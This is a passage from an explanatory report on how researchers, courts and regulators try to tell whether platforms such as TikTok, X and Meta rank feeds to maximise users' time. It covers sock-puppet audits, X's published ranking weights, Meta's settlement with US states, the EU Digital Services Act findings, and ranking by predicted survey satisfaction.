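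Personalisation makes outside verification harder because the predictions for each video differ between viewers. Researchers using a new test account learn little about how the app ranks videos for somebody with ten years of viewing history. Companies also constantly retrain and adjust their systems, so two tests a week apart may measure different systems.

Even a full copy of a ranking system's code may not reveal its goal, because a company can choose the weights by A/B test, and the metric used to judge the test may not appear in the code. Two companies could choose the same weights for likes and comments, one because those weights lengthened sessions and the other because they raised survey ratings. The companies would probably make different changes later, even if their code is identical today.

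### Test accounts on TikTok

In a *sock-puppet audit*, researchers test a platform with automated accounts whose behaviour they control. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, ran pairs of accounts on TikTok's website in summer 2021. Both accounts scrolled their feeds at the same time, but only one did what the researchers were testing, such as watching certain videos for longer. Even when both accounts behaved the same way, about two thirds of the posts differed, so the researchers had to look for larger differences.

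The researchers varied how much of each chosen video an account watched, from a quarter of its length to four full plays. They concluded that longer viewing influenced the feed more, but their measures did not all agree. The hashtags in an account's feed became similar to each other faster when it watched 75% of each chosen video than when it watched 25%, but the feed of the account that watched 25% diverged faster from its twin's. Following a creator had the strongest effect. The paper's abstract ranks liking second, while its detailed results put viewing time marginally ahead of liking, so the evidence for either order is weak.

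Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, measured how quickly TikTok's feed adapts. Their accounts rewatched and liked every video on an assigned topic and followed its creator. TikTok began showing noticeably more gaming videos after an average of 66 videos, and more food videos after 140. Over the whole experiment, 67% of the videos shown to the gaming accounts were about gaming. Because the accounts rewatched, liked and followed together, the result does not show how much of the change came from viewing time.

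In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) designed a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring up more videos on a chosen topic. Training it fully would have taken thousands of videos per topic, and TikTok's bot detection interfered, so they tested a simpler version that liked relevant videos and skipped the rest. After about 100 videos, it had received three times as many pet videos and twice as many sports videos as an account that only scrolled. An account set to seek sad videos about mental health received twice as many as the comparison account, rising to three times as many by the end. Each experiment used only one account, so some differences may be due to chance. Because the simpler version used likes, the results also don't show what viewing time alone would have done.

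### Can users get rid of a topic?

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can make TikTok stop showing them something. They studied the mobile app, which most people use, and found a way to copy one account's viewing history to several new accounts, so they could then make each account behave differently.

In a preliminary test, the researchers trained accounts to receive cooking videos, then changed how some of the accounts behaved. The table shows the share of cooking videos in each feed over the next 200 videos.

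| What the account did with cooking videos | Share of feed about cooking |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The researchers then ran 15 longer tests on cooking, fitness and sports betting. Pressing the button worked better than skipping in ten tests, with no clear difference in the other five. In 11 of the 15 tests, accounts that had been skipping a topic and then began watching it again received more of it than accounts that kept skipping. This was less common after an account had used the button. TikTok hides the button in a menu, so many people may not know it exists.

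The accounts in the last row of the table watched the cooking videos before rejecting them, and TikTok still removed most of those videos from the feed. A system that only showed people more of what they watched would not have removed them.

But the result does not rule out that TikTok is maximising time spent over months. Users who keep seeing videos they have rejected may leave, so a company that wanted their time would also act on the button. Long viewing is also some evidence of interest, so even a company that wanted only to satisfy users would take it into account. Sock puppets can show which signals a feed responds to, but a bot has no welfare, and its designer has to decide which videos it "wants".

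### What users' own records show

Researchers can study real rather than artificial behaviour by asking people to share their records, a method called *data donation*. EU law gives people the right to obtain the personal data a company holds about them, and 347 TikTok users gave theirs to researchers. Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues used these records in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) to estimate how much of each user's feed TikTok had chosen to fit that user's known interests.

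Researchers examined the first 1,000 videos TikTok showed to each of 220 users. They counted a video as personalised if it met any of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag with a video the user had recently liked, or having the same creator as one of the previous 50 videos. Slightly more than half of the videos qualified. But some would have qualified by chance, since about 20% still did when the researchers shuffled videos between users. They concluded that TikTok had personalised between 30% and 50% of the recommendations.

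This range depends on how well hashtags and creators indicate why a video was recommended. If TikTok recommends a gardening video to a user because people with similar habits enjoyed it, the video may share no hashtag or creator with anything she has seen. The method would not count that video as personalised, even though TikTok chose it for her.

Vombatkere and colleagues also report that liking and following influenced personalisation most. Users with the most personalised feeds had liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% among those with the least personalised feeds. This is weak evidence about what the algorithm uses, because some of the seven conditions depended on likes and follows. A user who likes many videos gives later videos more chances to meet those conditions, even if TikTok ignores her likes.

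Donated records are better at showing what people actually see, but they don't include the videos that TikTok considered and rejected, so researchers can't compare its choices with the alternatives. Vombatkere and colleagues suggest that TikTok may show people unfamiliar videos to learn their interests or to keep them coming back, and the records fit both explanations.

### Changing the feed from outside

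Researchers can use a browser extension to change what real users see without the platform's help, as in the experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X described earlier. They can also ask those users how they felt, which they cannot do with bots.

That experiment gave good evidence that X's feed was not maximising time on desktop computers. It is much harder to prove that a feed does maximise time. If researchers tried five alternatives and all of them reduced time, a sixth might still have increased it. A feed that the company tuned for satisfaction could also keep users longer than five poor alternatives.

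A browser extension usually has access only to the posts the platform sends to the browser, perhaps a few dozen out of thousands of candidates. Participants also know they have installed research software, which may change how they behave.

### How quickly TikTok audits go out of date

Mosnar, Tibensky and six colleagues spent about nine months of working time trying to repeat earlier audits of TikTok (*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, 2025). They report that some of the original code was incomplete and some had disappeared. TikTok had also changed since those audits. About one video in four was now an advert and one in 20 a livestream, and the website's structure changed several times during their work. TikTok banned five of their accounts towards the end of the experiment and another 15 afterwards.

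When they ran their own version in early 2025, watching had become the strongest signal, ahead of following and liking. Watching a video four times had a strong effect, while watching it twice had little more effect than watching it once. These results suggest that TikTok now relies more on behaviour that users may not think of as a choice.

Another possible explanation is that TikTok ignored likes and follows made through its website, which would make watching look more important than it is in the app. When the researchers asked TikTok for the data it held on their accounts, the data included nearly all of the viewing but few of the likes and follows. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only the website.

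The results also depended on their choice of measure. The popularity of recommended videos did not consistently distinguish accounts that expressed an interest from those that didn't, while comparing hashtags showed clearer differences. Mosnar and colleagues also point out that some earlier tests had accounts spend less time on videos they were supposedly interested in than on others. The 2021 and 2025 results therefore can't show exactly how TikTok's algorithm changed. Researchers would need to repeat the same test regularly, with the same measures, to show that.

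### What X has published

X has published more of its ranking code than other large social networks, starting in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter. The table shows what each main release added.

| Release | What X published | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the ranking code and some weights | The trained model, key settings and data |
| 2025 | An update that used Grok, X's language model, in ranking and moderation | Grok's instructions and internal parameters, among other parts |
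| January 2026 | The structure of a new ranking system | Weights, model parameters and training data |
| August 2026 | Weights and code for filtering posts | Systems that use Grok to predict rule-breaking |

In 2023, readers learned a good deal from a single file that listed Twitter's ranking weights, including the heavy weight on replies. But CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* noted that important parameters and data were missing. Without the trained model, outsiders could not calculate which posts would produce replies, so they could not predict the order of a feed from the weight alone.

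In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the 2025 code, about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it. In 13 places they could trace no further because the code depended on something X had not published. For example, the code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, but X can override that number on its own servers. The parts that rank and filter posts were among the hardest to inspect.

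They also found 36 references to missing settings in code that X's system no longer used. Someone searching the release for missing pieces could easily count these as secrets, even though they had no effect on the feed.

X's January 2026 release of its timeline algorithm shows that viewing time is one of the inputs. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, the system predicts whether a person will spend a long time on a post or watch more than half of a video, along with likes, replies, blocks and other actions. A value model combines these predictions, but X did not publish the weights at the time, so outsiders could not tell how much a long view counted compared with a like.

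In May, X (2026) added code that lets people run the system from start to finish, and in August it published the weights. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that the weight on a reply had fallen from 13.5 to 5. That doesn't by itself show that replies count for less, because only the size of a weight relative to the others affects the order of posts. If X had halved every weight, every feed would have stayed the same. Antipov (2026) reports on a Russian security news site that copying a link to a post now counts 40 times as much as a like.

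If X runs the code it published, outsiders can use these weights to check how much X currently rewards a long look at a post. Keith Coleman, a vice president at X, said that it does. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that outside researchers had trained and run the scoring system before the release. This shows that the code works, but not that X's servers run the same code or that a model the researchers trained makes the same predictions as X's own.

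Elon Musk, X's owner, seems to have recognised this gap. In July 2026 he promised to invite outside reviewers to check whether the running system matches the public code, according to the Taiwanese report *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (TechNews, 2026). Such a check would improve on publishing code alone, but it would not explain why X chose those weights.

### The dispute over Meta's 2020 experiment

Researchers who work with a platform can avoid many of these problems. In Meta's 2020 election research, academics could compare ranked and chronological feeds inside Facebook and Instagram. But Meta still controlled the ranking system and changed it during the experiment.

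In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency measures around the November election to limit false claims about voter fraud. The measures were in force for much of the experiment, which ran from late September to late December. They affected the comparison group, who had the ordinary ranked feed. Bagchi and colleagues showed that this feed had contained less misinformation than usual, and argued that readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation.

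A temporary change to the ranking system could considerably alter the size of the experiment's result. Untrustworthy sources made up 2.6% of posts in the ranked feed and about 4.4% in the chronological one, an increase of 69%. Suppose that emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's share by a quarter throughout. Its usual share would then have been about 3.5%, and switching to a chronological feed would have raised it by only 27%. This is only an illustration, because the quarter is invented and the measures did not cover the whole experiment.

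Guess and colleagues, who ran the experiment, stood by their findings. They assigned people to the two feeds at random, so their comparison is still valid for the feeds as they were that autumn. The dispute is about whether the result also applies to Facebook at other times. To settle that, outsiders would need a dated record of every important change to the ranking, or a repeat of the experiment in an ordinary month.

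### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives regulators and researchers access they could not get with bots. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce serious risks to the public, including those from their recommender systems. The table lists the provisions most relevant to ranking.

| Provision | What it requires | What it could reveal about time spent |
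|---|---|---|
| Article 27 | Platforms must describe their main ranking criteria in plain language | Whether viewing time is an important input |
| Article 37 | Independent auditors must check each large platform every year | Whether internal records match the company's account |
| Article 40(3) | Large platforms must explain their algorithms and how they test them if regulators ask | Which results the company uses to judge a change |
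| Article 40(4) | Approved researchers can obtain non-public data to study serious risks | How ranking changes affected users |
| Article 40(12) | Qualifying researchers can use publicly accessible data | What people post, but not why the system ranked it |

An Article 27 notice can be accurate without revealing what the ranking system optimises. "We consider how long you watch" would be true of both apps in the worked example. Article 37 audits could go much further, but the platform pays for them, and Bekavac and Mayer cite a warning that audits without concrete methods can become "audit-washing". An auditor might confirm that a company has a process for reviewing its algorithm without checking which results the company uses to decide whether a change goes ahead.

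Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act is the most promising route for researchers. The law neither mentions source code nor excludes it from requests. The detailed rules for these requests took effect only in October 2025, so researchers have had little time to obtain data, let alone publish results.

Researchers have had enough trouble getting access to public data that regulators have stepped in. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get this data. In December it fined X €120 million for transparency failures, including obstructing researchers. Mosnar and colleagues argue that Article 40(12) permits research with bots even where a platform's terms forbid it, but TikTok still banned their accounts.

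### Why companies keep their systems secret

Companies worry that spammers will exploit what they disclose about their ranking systems. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X gave this reason for withholding the systems that predict rule-breaking. It is a good reason to keep some filters private, because a spammer who knew exactly which phrases triggered a filter could avoid them.

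The same worry applies less strongly to ranking weights, because creators already work out what a platform rewards by trial and error, as they did with watch time on YouTube. Still, if a copied link is worth 40 likes, some people will organise groups to copy each other's links. Now that X has published its weights, researchers can see whether this kind of manipulation increases.

Privacy is a more serious obstacle to sharing training data, because removing names from viewing records may not protect someone with unusual habits. In 2021 Facebook cited privacy when it shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political adverts with a browser extension. Volunteers had installed the extension, and an FTC official objected to Facebook's suggestion that its privacy settlement with the agency required the shutdown. Privacy is no reason to withhold the average effects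 of an A/B test on a million people, because those averages reveal nothing about any one of them.

A ranking system can also be a valuable trade secret, and copying it could save a rival years of work. Article 40 therefore lets a platform ask the regulator to change a data request that would expose confidential information or weaken the platform's security. A confidential audit can avoid most of this harm. The public would then have to trust the auditor's conclusions, which is easier than trusting the company's.

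### What evidence would settle the question?

The most useful evidence would be a complete record of a company's A/B tests and what it decided after each one. When a change raises both time and satisfaction, a company with either goal would launch it, so those cases reveal little. An auditor should look at the tests in which the two measures moved in opposite directions. Here are invented results for two companies:

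| Result of the test | Number of tests | Launched by company A | Launched by company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time rose, satisfaction fell | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Time fell, satisfaction rose | 100 | 5 | 70 |

Company A is selecting for time spent, even if its code or public statements suggest otherwise. The auditor would need to see the rejected tests as well as the launches. She would also need to make the same comparison for retention and revenue, because a change that raises time spent often raises those too. If a company never measures satisfaction, the auditor can't make this comparison, but she can report that the company's tests would not have stopped it from launching a harmful change.

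An outside auditor who was given a ranking system's code would have to check that it was the code the company used. She could pick live requests at random, run them through the code with the same data, and compare the resulting feeds with the ones users received. If the company secretly handled 1% of requests differently, a random sample of 500 would have a 99.3% chance of including at least one of them.

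Litigation has made some internal records public, and the proposed settlement between Meta and the US states provides for an auditor. But records of past decisions can show only what a company was aiming for. To learn how that aim affects users, an auditor would need the company to lower the weight on viewing time for a random group of users for several months, then measure how their time in the app and their welfare changed.

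## What have courts and regulators found and ordered?

In 2026 US courts awarded damages to one young user and limited the hours that minors can spend on Meta's apps, but the main orders do not specify what Meta's feeds should optimise. The European Commission has gone further by suggesting that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal, though its finding is preliminary.

### Company targets for time

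In 2015 Zuckerberg aimed for a 12% increase in time spent. YouTube had a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, and Mosseri wanted Instagram to pass TikTok. Lanier showed jurors Instagram milestones that rose from 40 minutes a day in 2023 to 46 in 2026, a 15% increase.

A company can reach some of these targets without anyone using its app for longer. YouTube could reach a billion hours a day by finding new viewers, since two billion people watching for half an hour add up to the same total as one billion watching for an hour. New viewers raise the average minutes per user only if they watch for longer than the existing average. That average can also rise because people leave. Suppose half of an app's 100 users spend 70 minutes a day on it and the other half spend ten, for an average of 40. If 17 of the light users quit, the average rises to about 46, although the remaining users haven't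 changed their habits.

Zuckerberg testified that Meta moved away from time goals starting in 2017 and that the milestones were not goals. The 2015 aim doesn't contradict him, since it came before the change. The milestones could have been forecasts of how long people would use the app, made to help plan servers or advertising sales. A forecast becomes a target when managers reward staff for reaching it or hold them to account for missing it. The milestones alone don't show whether that happened at Instagram, and bonus plans or performance reviews would be better evidence.

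Even if he is right about the milestones, his answer covers only one of the three roles time spent can play. Time spent on Instagram could rise from 40 minutes to 46 through A/B tests alone, without any team being given a target. If each successful test added 0.5%, that increase would take 28 successful tests, or about nine a year.

The states that sued Meta also disputed how it counted time spent on Instagram and Facebook. They argued that Meta had skewed its figures downward, and in February 2026 a federal judge ordered it to give them updated ones (Eslinger, *Meta Must Redo User Engagement Data In Mental Health MDL*, 2026). Averaging by account can greatly understate how much time each person spends. If a girl spends an hour a day on each of two Instagram accounts, a company that averages this way records two users at one hour each instead of one person at two hours.

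### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to Geo News' *Meta settles with teen during trial testing claims social media caused depression* (2026). Because negligence means failing to take reasonable care, jurors could find against the companies without deciding that either intended to addict her or maximise her time.

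The jury's verdict concerns one person. It is compatible with the small average effects in the deactivation experiments, because an app could have little effect on most people's mood and still seriously harm a few of them. The jury also didn't have to work out how a better ranking system would behave, and an award of damages doesn't require anyone to build one.

The $6 million award is tiny for Meta, which took in about that much from advertising every 13 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. The verdict matters more as a guide to what other juries might do, because thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won the same amount, the companies would owe $12 billion.

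The next test cases ended without verdicts. Two teenagers settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies. Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial began on 28 October, but Meta settled with one of the two plaintiffs days before it began and with the other plaintiff two days after. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both, so Snap was the only remaining defendant. These settlements are weak evidence about who was right, since a company may settle a poor claim to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

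### The New Mexico ruling

In August 2026 a New Mexico judge found that the "purpose and effect" of Meta's platforms "is to optimize engagement". A court is better placed than outside researchers to establish a company's purpose, because it can demand internal documents and hear managers testify under oath. But engagement includes likes, comments and shares as well as viewing time, so we can't tell from the finding how much weight Meta gives to viewing time.

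The judge limited minors to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, but declined to order changes to the algorithm. The ruling cited the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, and Section 230, a federal law that generally stops people from suing a platform over what its users post. An order to recommend fewer videos about dieting, for example, would interfere with what Meta shows people. A limit on hours is easier to defend because it applies regardless of what the videos contain.

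It is less clear that the First Amendment protects a system that only predicts how long people will watch. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court described a platform's choices about what to include in its feed as protected speech, but left open how this applies to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. Meta could argue that its decision to reward viewing time is an editorial choice. A critic could reply that nobody at the company is expressing an opinion when a model predicts that a particular user will spend longer on videos of car crashes.

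Geo News reports on a separate New Mexico case, which was not about time spent. Jurors decided that Meta had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech. In October the judge set the penalty at $25 billion, and Meta said it would appeal.

### What Meta agreed with the states

Meta settled with the states less than ten days into their trial in Oakland, which could have lasted through October (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Judge Gonzalez Rogers entered the consent judgment on 26 August, the day the states announced the deal, and it took effect the next day. The judgment ends the states' claims about both harmful design and children's data.

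Meta denies the allegations and admits no liability. Under the agreement, other courts can't treat its terms as the standard of care a company owes its users. Individuals and school districts can continue their own lawsuits.

PPC Land (2026) sets out the terms of the judgment in detail. The table shows the main defaults for users under 18.

| Measure | Default | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
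| Daily limit | Two hours in total across the Meta apps it covers | Messaging, settings and videos of at least 22 minutes |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | Messaging and settings |
| Notifications at night | Off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | Urgent notices about security or the platform's integrity |
| Notifications during school | Muted on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m., mid-August to mid-June | Messages, and notices about security or integrity |

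A boy who has spent two hours on short clips can therefore still watch a 25-minute documentary. Because creators might pad their videos to reach 22 minutes, as some did when YouTube began to reward watch time, compilations of short clips don't qualify as long videos, and neither do videos stretched with silence or a still image. When a teenager reaches the limit, Meta may not suggest that he watch a long video, open his messages or switch to another of its apps.

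A teenager can make these limits stricter but needs a supervising parent's approval to relax them. The parent must first choose whether the change lasts for the day, a week, 30 days or until someone changes it back. Time on linked accounts counts towards the same two hours, and Meta must try to detect unlinked accounts that belong to the same person.

The time limits don't apply to teenagers whom Meta mistakes for adults. Within a year, Meta must start using age checks that meet set accuracy targets. If it licenses a commercial method, that method may misclassify as adults at most 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds. If Meta builds its own, the maximums for the first year are 14% and 7%. A compliant method could therefore still leave 10% or more of 16- and 17-year-olds without a time limit.

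### Pauses, feeds and the auditor

Meta must interrupt teenagers by default after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, with pauses that become longer or more prominent as the day's use increases. It must also show them a clear notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use. Meta must give an independent auditor data on how the pauses perform among teenagers who average at least 60 minutes a day, and separately among those who average at least 90.

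Those data could help show whether the pauses reduce total use or merely bring people back refreshed. But the agreement doesn't require the pauses to reduce use by any particular amount. If they don't work, Meta can keep the design and still be presumed to have complied, as long as it has assessed the pauses, considered changes and documented why it decided against them.

Teenagers will also be able to choose a feed that shows posts from accounts they follow or have befriended, newest first. Meta must offer this feed within ten days of identifying a new teenage account and repeat the offer every 90 days unless the user turns the reminders off. It may not preselect either answer. A similar feed reduced the time adults spent on the platforms in the 2020 election experiment, so this option could reduce use more than the pauses do among teenagers who choose it. It is uncertain how many will,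 because the personalised feed remains the default unless a parent changes it.

The auditor will monitor Meta's compliance for five years. According to the California Attorney General's Office, the auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources", will report regularly and can take concerns directly to the states. Some powers are weaker. For example, the auditor can recommend how far Meta should rely on age signals from Apple and Google, but Meta doesn't have to agree. The auditor could also confirm that the app locks after two hours without finding out what the feed was optimising for during that time.

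It is too early to know how well these measures work. Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses and the chronological option, and until August 2027 for the age checks. The terms are a compromise, as Calvert (2026) points out in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, so they don't show what the court would have ordered after a full trial.

### What the settlement costs

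The main payment schedule in the settlement totals $16.68 billion over ten years. PPC Land adds two smaller payments listed elsewhere in the documents, for a maximum of $17.21 billion and a guaranteed minimum of $12.19 billion. Meta's figure was about $18 billion. The difference may come from Texas, which settled separately on the same day for more than $1 billion, as ComplexDiscovery reports.

The yearly instalments are small compared with Meta's income. The guaranteed instalment is about $1.17 billion, which Meta earned from advertising in less than two days in the second quarter of 2026. The amount also doesn't depend on how long teenagers use the apps, so if Meta finds a way, within the limits, to get each teenager to spend another minute a day on them, it keeps the extra advertising income.

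Meta owes the remaining $5.02 billion in the schedule only if its competitors Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent limits, and if those with annual profits above $10 billion also take on comparable payments to the states. EPIC, a US privacy group, calls Meta's new commitments an improvement but stresses that this money is not guaranteed.

Matching limits would also trigger stricter rules for Meta. The night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the daily limit would fall to 60 minutes for each app, with a maximum of two hours across Meta's apps. The California Attorney General's Office describes this as a one-hour limit, which is accurate for a girl who uses only Instagram, but one who splits her time equally between Instagram and Facebook would still have two hours.

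In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, saying that teenagers who face restrictions on one app "simply move to another". Meta has an interest in restricting its competitors, even though it could owe another $5 billion if they agree. But its claim about switching is plausible, because people who left Facebook in the 2020 deactivation study moved most of that time to other apps. Those people were adults paid to leave, though, and teenagers may behave differently.

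New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the settlement weaker than what his state obtained, according to Fortune (2026). New Mexico's limit allows more hours, since two hours a day comes to 60 hours in a 30-day month. A monthly limit, unlike a daily one, also lets a teenager spend ten hours on the app in one day and make up for it later.

### The European Commission's findings on TikTok

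Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require very large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks. A platform can therefore break the law by failing to check whether it keeps people up late, even if it never intended to do so. The European Commission doesn't need to prove that the platform is trying to maximise time spent.

In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the Act, citing features including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. The Commission said that a constant supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). This is similar to the two-selves model, in which an item that appeals to the impulsive self leads the user straight to the next one.

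TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them. A final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of ByteDance's worldwide turnover, or about $11 billion if turnover reached the $186 billion that ByteDance reportedly hoped for in 2025.

The Commission made further preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta during the year.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Subject |
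|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design |
| 29 April | Meta | Children under 13 on Instagram and Facebook |
| July | TikTok | Protection of minors |
| 10 July | Meta | Addictive design |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed |

A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case, and the company can reply before any final decision. In the November finding, the most relevant to ranking, the Commission argues that TikTok treats watching or liking videos about sadness, isolation or body image as a sign of interest and shows users more of them, which can worsen anxiety or an existing eating disorder. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the same reasoning could apply to other very large platforms with similar feeds.

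According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission believes that TikTok's algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests to see less of something. The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on those requests, make its controls easier to find, test the algorithm regularly and disable viewing time as a recommendation signal. TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users have direct control over what they see, according to Cybernews's *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

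Independent tests partly support both sides. In their audit, Mosnar and colleagues found that watching was the strongest signal, but Kaplan and colleagues found that the "Not Interested" button could outweigh it for subjects such as cooking. The button may work less well on videos about sadness, which are harder for a system to recognise as a single topic. People who feel low may also be less likely to use it.

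### Would removing viewing time as a signal help?

Disabling viewing time as a signal would stop TikTok from treating a long look at an upsetting video as a sign that the user wants more. But the company could still optimise for time by using A/B tests to pick whichever version of the feed had the longest sessions.

The change would also make recommendations worse for people who rarely like videos or follow accounts. If a woman never does either, her viewing is most of the information the system has about her. Without it, she might see more videos that are popular with everyone and fewer of the woodworking videos she came for. Ignoring viewing time only for sensitive subjects would avoid much of this loss, but someone would have to decide which subjects are sensitive, and the system would have to identify them.

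### What does a cap on minutes change?

A cap on minutes limits how long someone can spend on a feed, but the company may still prefer the feed that is worse for them. The woman in the earlier example would watch feed A for 20 minutes or feed B for 45 instead of phoning a friend. A minute of feed A is worth 0.5 points more to her than a minute on the phone, and a minute of feed B is worth 0.2 points less.

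| Cap | Feed that maximises time | Change in her welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | B, for 45 minutes | −9 |
| 30 minutes | B, for 30 minutes | −6 |
| 20 minutes | Either, for 20 minutes | −4 with B, +10 with A |

The 30-minute cap reduces her loss by a third, but the company still picks feed B. With a 20-minute cap, the company has no reason to prefer either feed, because both keep her watching until the app locks. It could then choose feed A without losing viewing time, but it might instead choose whichever feed gets more ad clicks.

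A 30-minute cap harms her if she is stuck at a bus stop with little else to do, because feed B would then leave her only 21 points better off instead of 31.5. The cap is the same on both evenings. A parent can correct some of these cases with an override, but has to know how the teenager would otherwise spend the time.

Two hours is also a high limit for many people. It is more than two and a half times Instagram's 2026 milestone of 46 minutes, although that figure is an average for all users and many teenagers will exceed it. The cap doesn't affect a teenager who spends half an hour a day on the app, and a system that maximises time can still add 90 minutes to his daily use. With heavy users already at the limit, the company may try harder to increase lighter users' time.

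The largest gap is time spent on other apps. Even if Snap, TikTok and YouTube each adopted a one-hour limit, a teenager could still spend two hours a day on Meta's apps and one on each of the others, for a total of five hours, not counting messages and long videos. Adults would have no limit, even though the experiments that found weak self-control were on adults.

The night block may do more good than the daily limit, even though neither changes the ranking. A daily limit stops people at different times, so a girl who reaches hers at 8 p.m. knows her friends are still online. The night block turns off all their feeds at midnight, so she misses less by going to bed. This addresses the collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, in which people use an app because they would be worse off as the only one without it. But it works only if her friends don't move to TikTok or carry on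 in a group chat, which the block leaves open.

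## What could apps optimise instead?

Apps could rank items by how satisfied users are likely to be, by whether users will still return in several months, or by what users ask to see. In published tests, ranking by predicted satisfaction has usually raised engagement too. That result makes the method easy for a company to adopt, but it also means the tests provide little evidence about cases where users would be better off leaving sooner.

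### Predicting survey answers

To rank by satisfaction, a company asks a small sample of users about a video they have just watched. It trains a model on their answers to predict what every user would say about every candidate video. It then gives this prediction a weight in the value model, alongside predicted likes and viewing time. YouTube keeps some answers out of the training data to check the predictions against.

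YouTube was using this method by 2019. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking system with several competing objectives. According to KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019), the system predicted both engagement, such as time spent watching recommended videos, and satisfaction, such as survey responses. A new network design improved its performance on both. That result doesn't show which of the two YouTube favoured when they conflicted.

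Facebook asked users whether posts were "worth your time". In a 15-day test in 2020, it used predicted answers to help rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports this figure, drawing on public evidence and a day of discussion among academics and staff from seven platforms. Cunningham and colleagues warn that "worth your time" is a low bar, and that people rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale. One YouTube survey therefore offered mostly favourable answers, ranging from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

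Facebook now asks some viewers of Reels, its short videos, how well a video matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when its earlier rules identified a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In A/B tests on more than 10 million people, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

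A video can match someone's interests without being good for them. A man trying to stop gambling could truthfully say that a video of betting tips matches his interests.

### One answer for 10,000 views

Surveys interrupt people, so companies show few of them, and most users ignore the ones they see. Kuaishou shows a survey on about 0.5% of video views, and users answer fewer than 2% of those surveys (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). Each answer therefore has to represent more than 10,000 views. At these rates, someone who watches 240 short videos a day would answer about one survey every six weeks.

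The model must therefore predict most people's satisfaction from their behaviour and from other people's answers. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with real answers. If predictions and answers both follow normal distributions, the 2% of videos with the highest predictions would be only about half a standard deviation more satisfying than average.

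Kuaishou's engineers trained a separate part of the ranking model on the survey answers, so that the far more numerous behavioural records wouldn't outweigh them. They tested it for a week in two parts of a short-video platform.

| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Time in the app | +0.40% | +0.34% |
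| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

Users gave better answers and stayed longer. But Li and colleagues list time in the app as one of their measures of satisfaction, as does *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), a later paper on short-video ranking. A change that made people more satisfied and let them leave sooner would score worse on that measure.

Kuaishou shows the survey only after a person has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so it misses people who swipe away at once. The survey also appears during the video, before people can know whether they will regret how long they spent watching that evening.

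### Who answers?

Traverse, Potter and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, found that people are more likely to answer a survey when they are satisfied. Suppose an app shows equal numbers of surveys on comedy and news videos:

| | Comedy | News | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys shown | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
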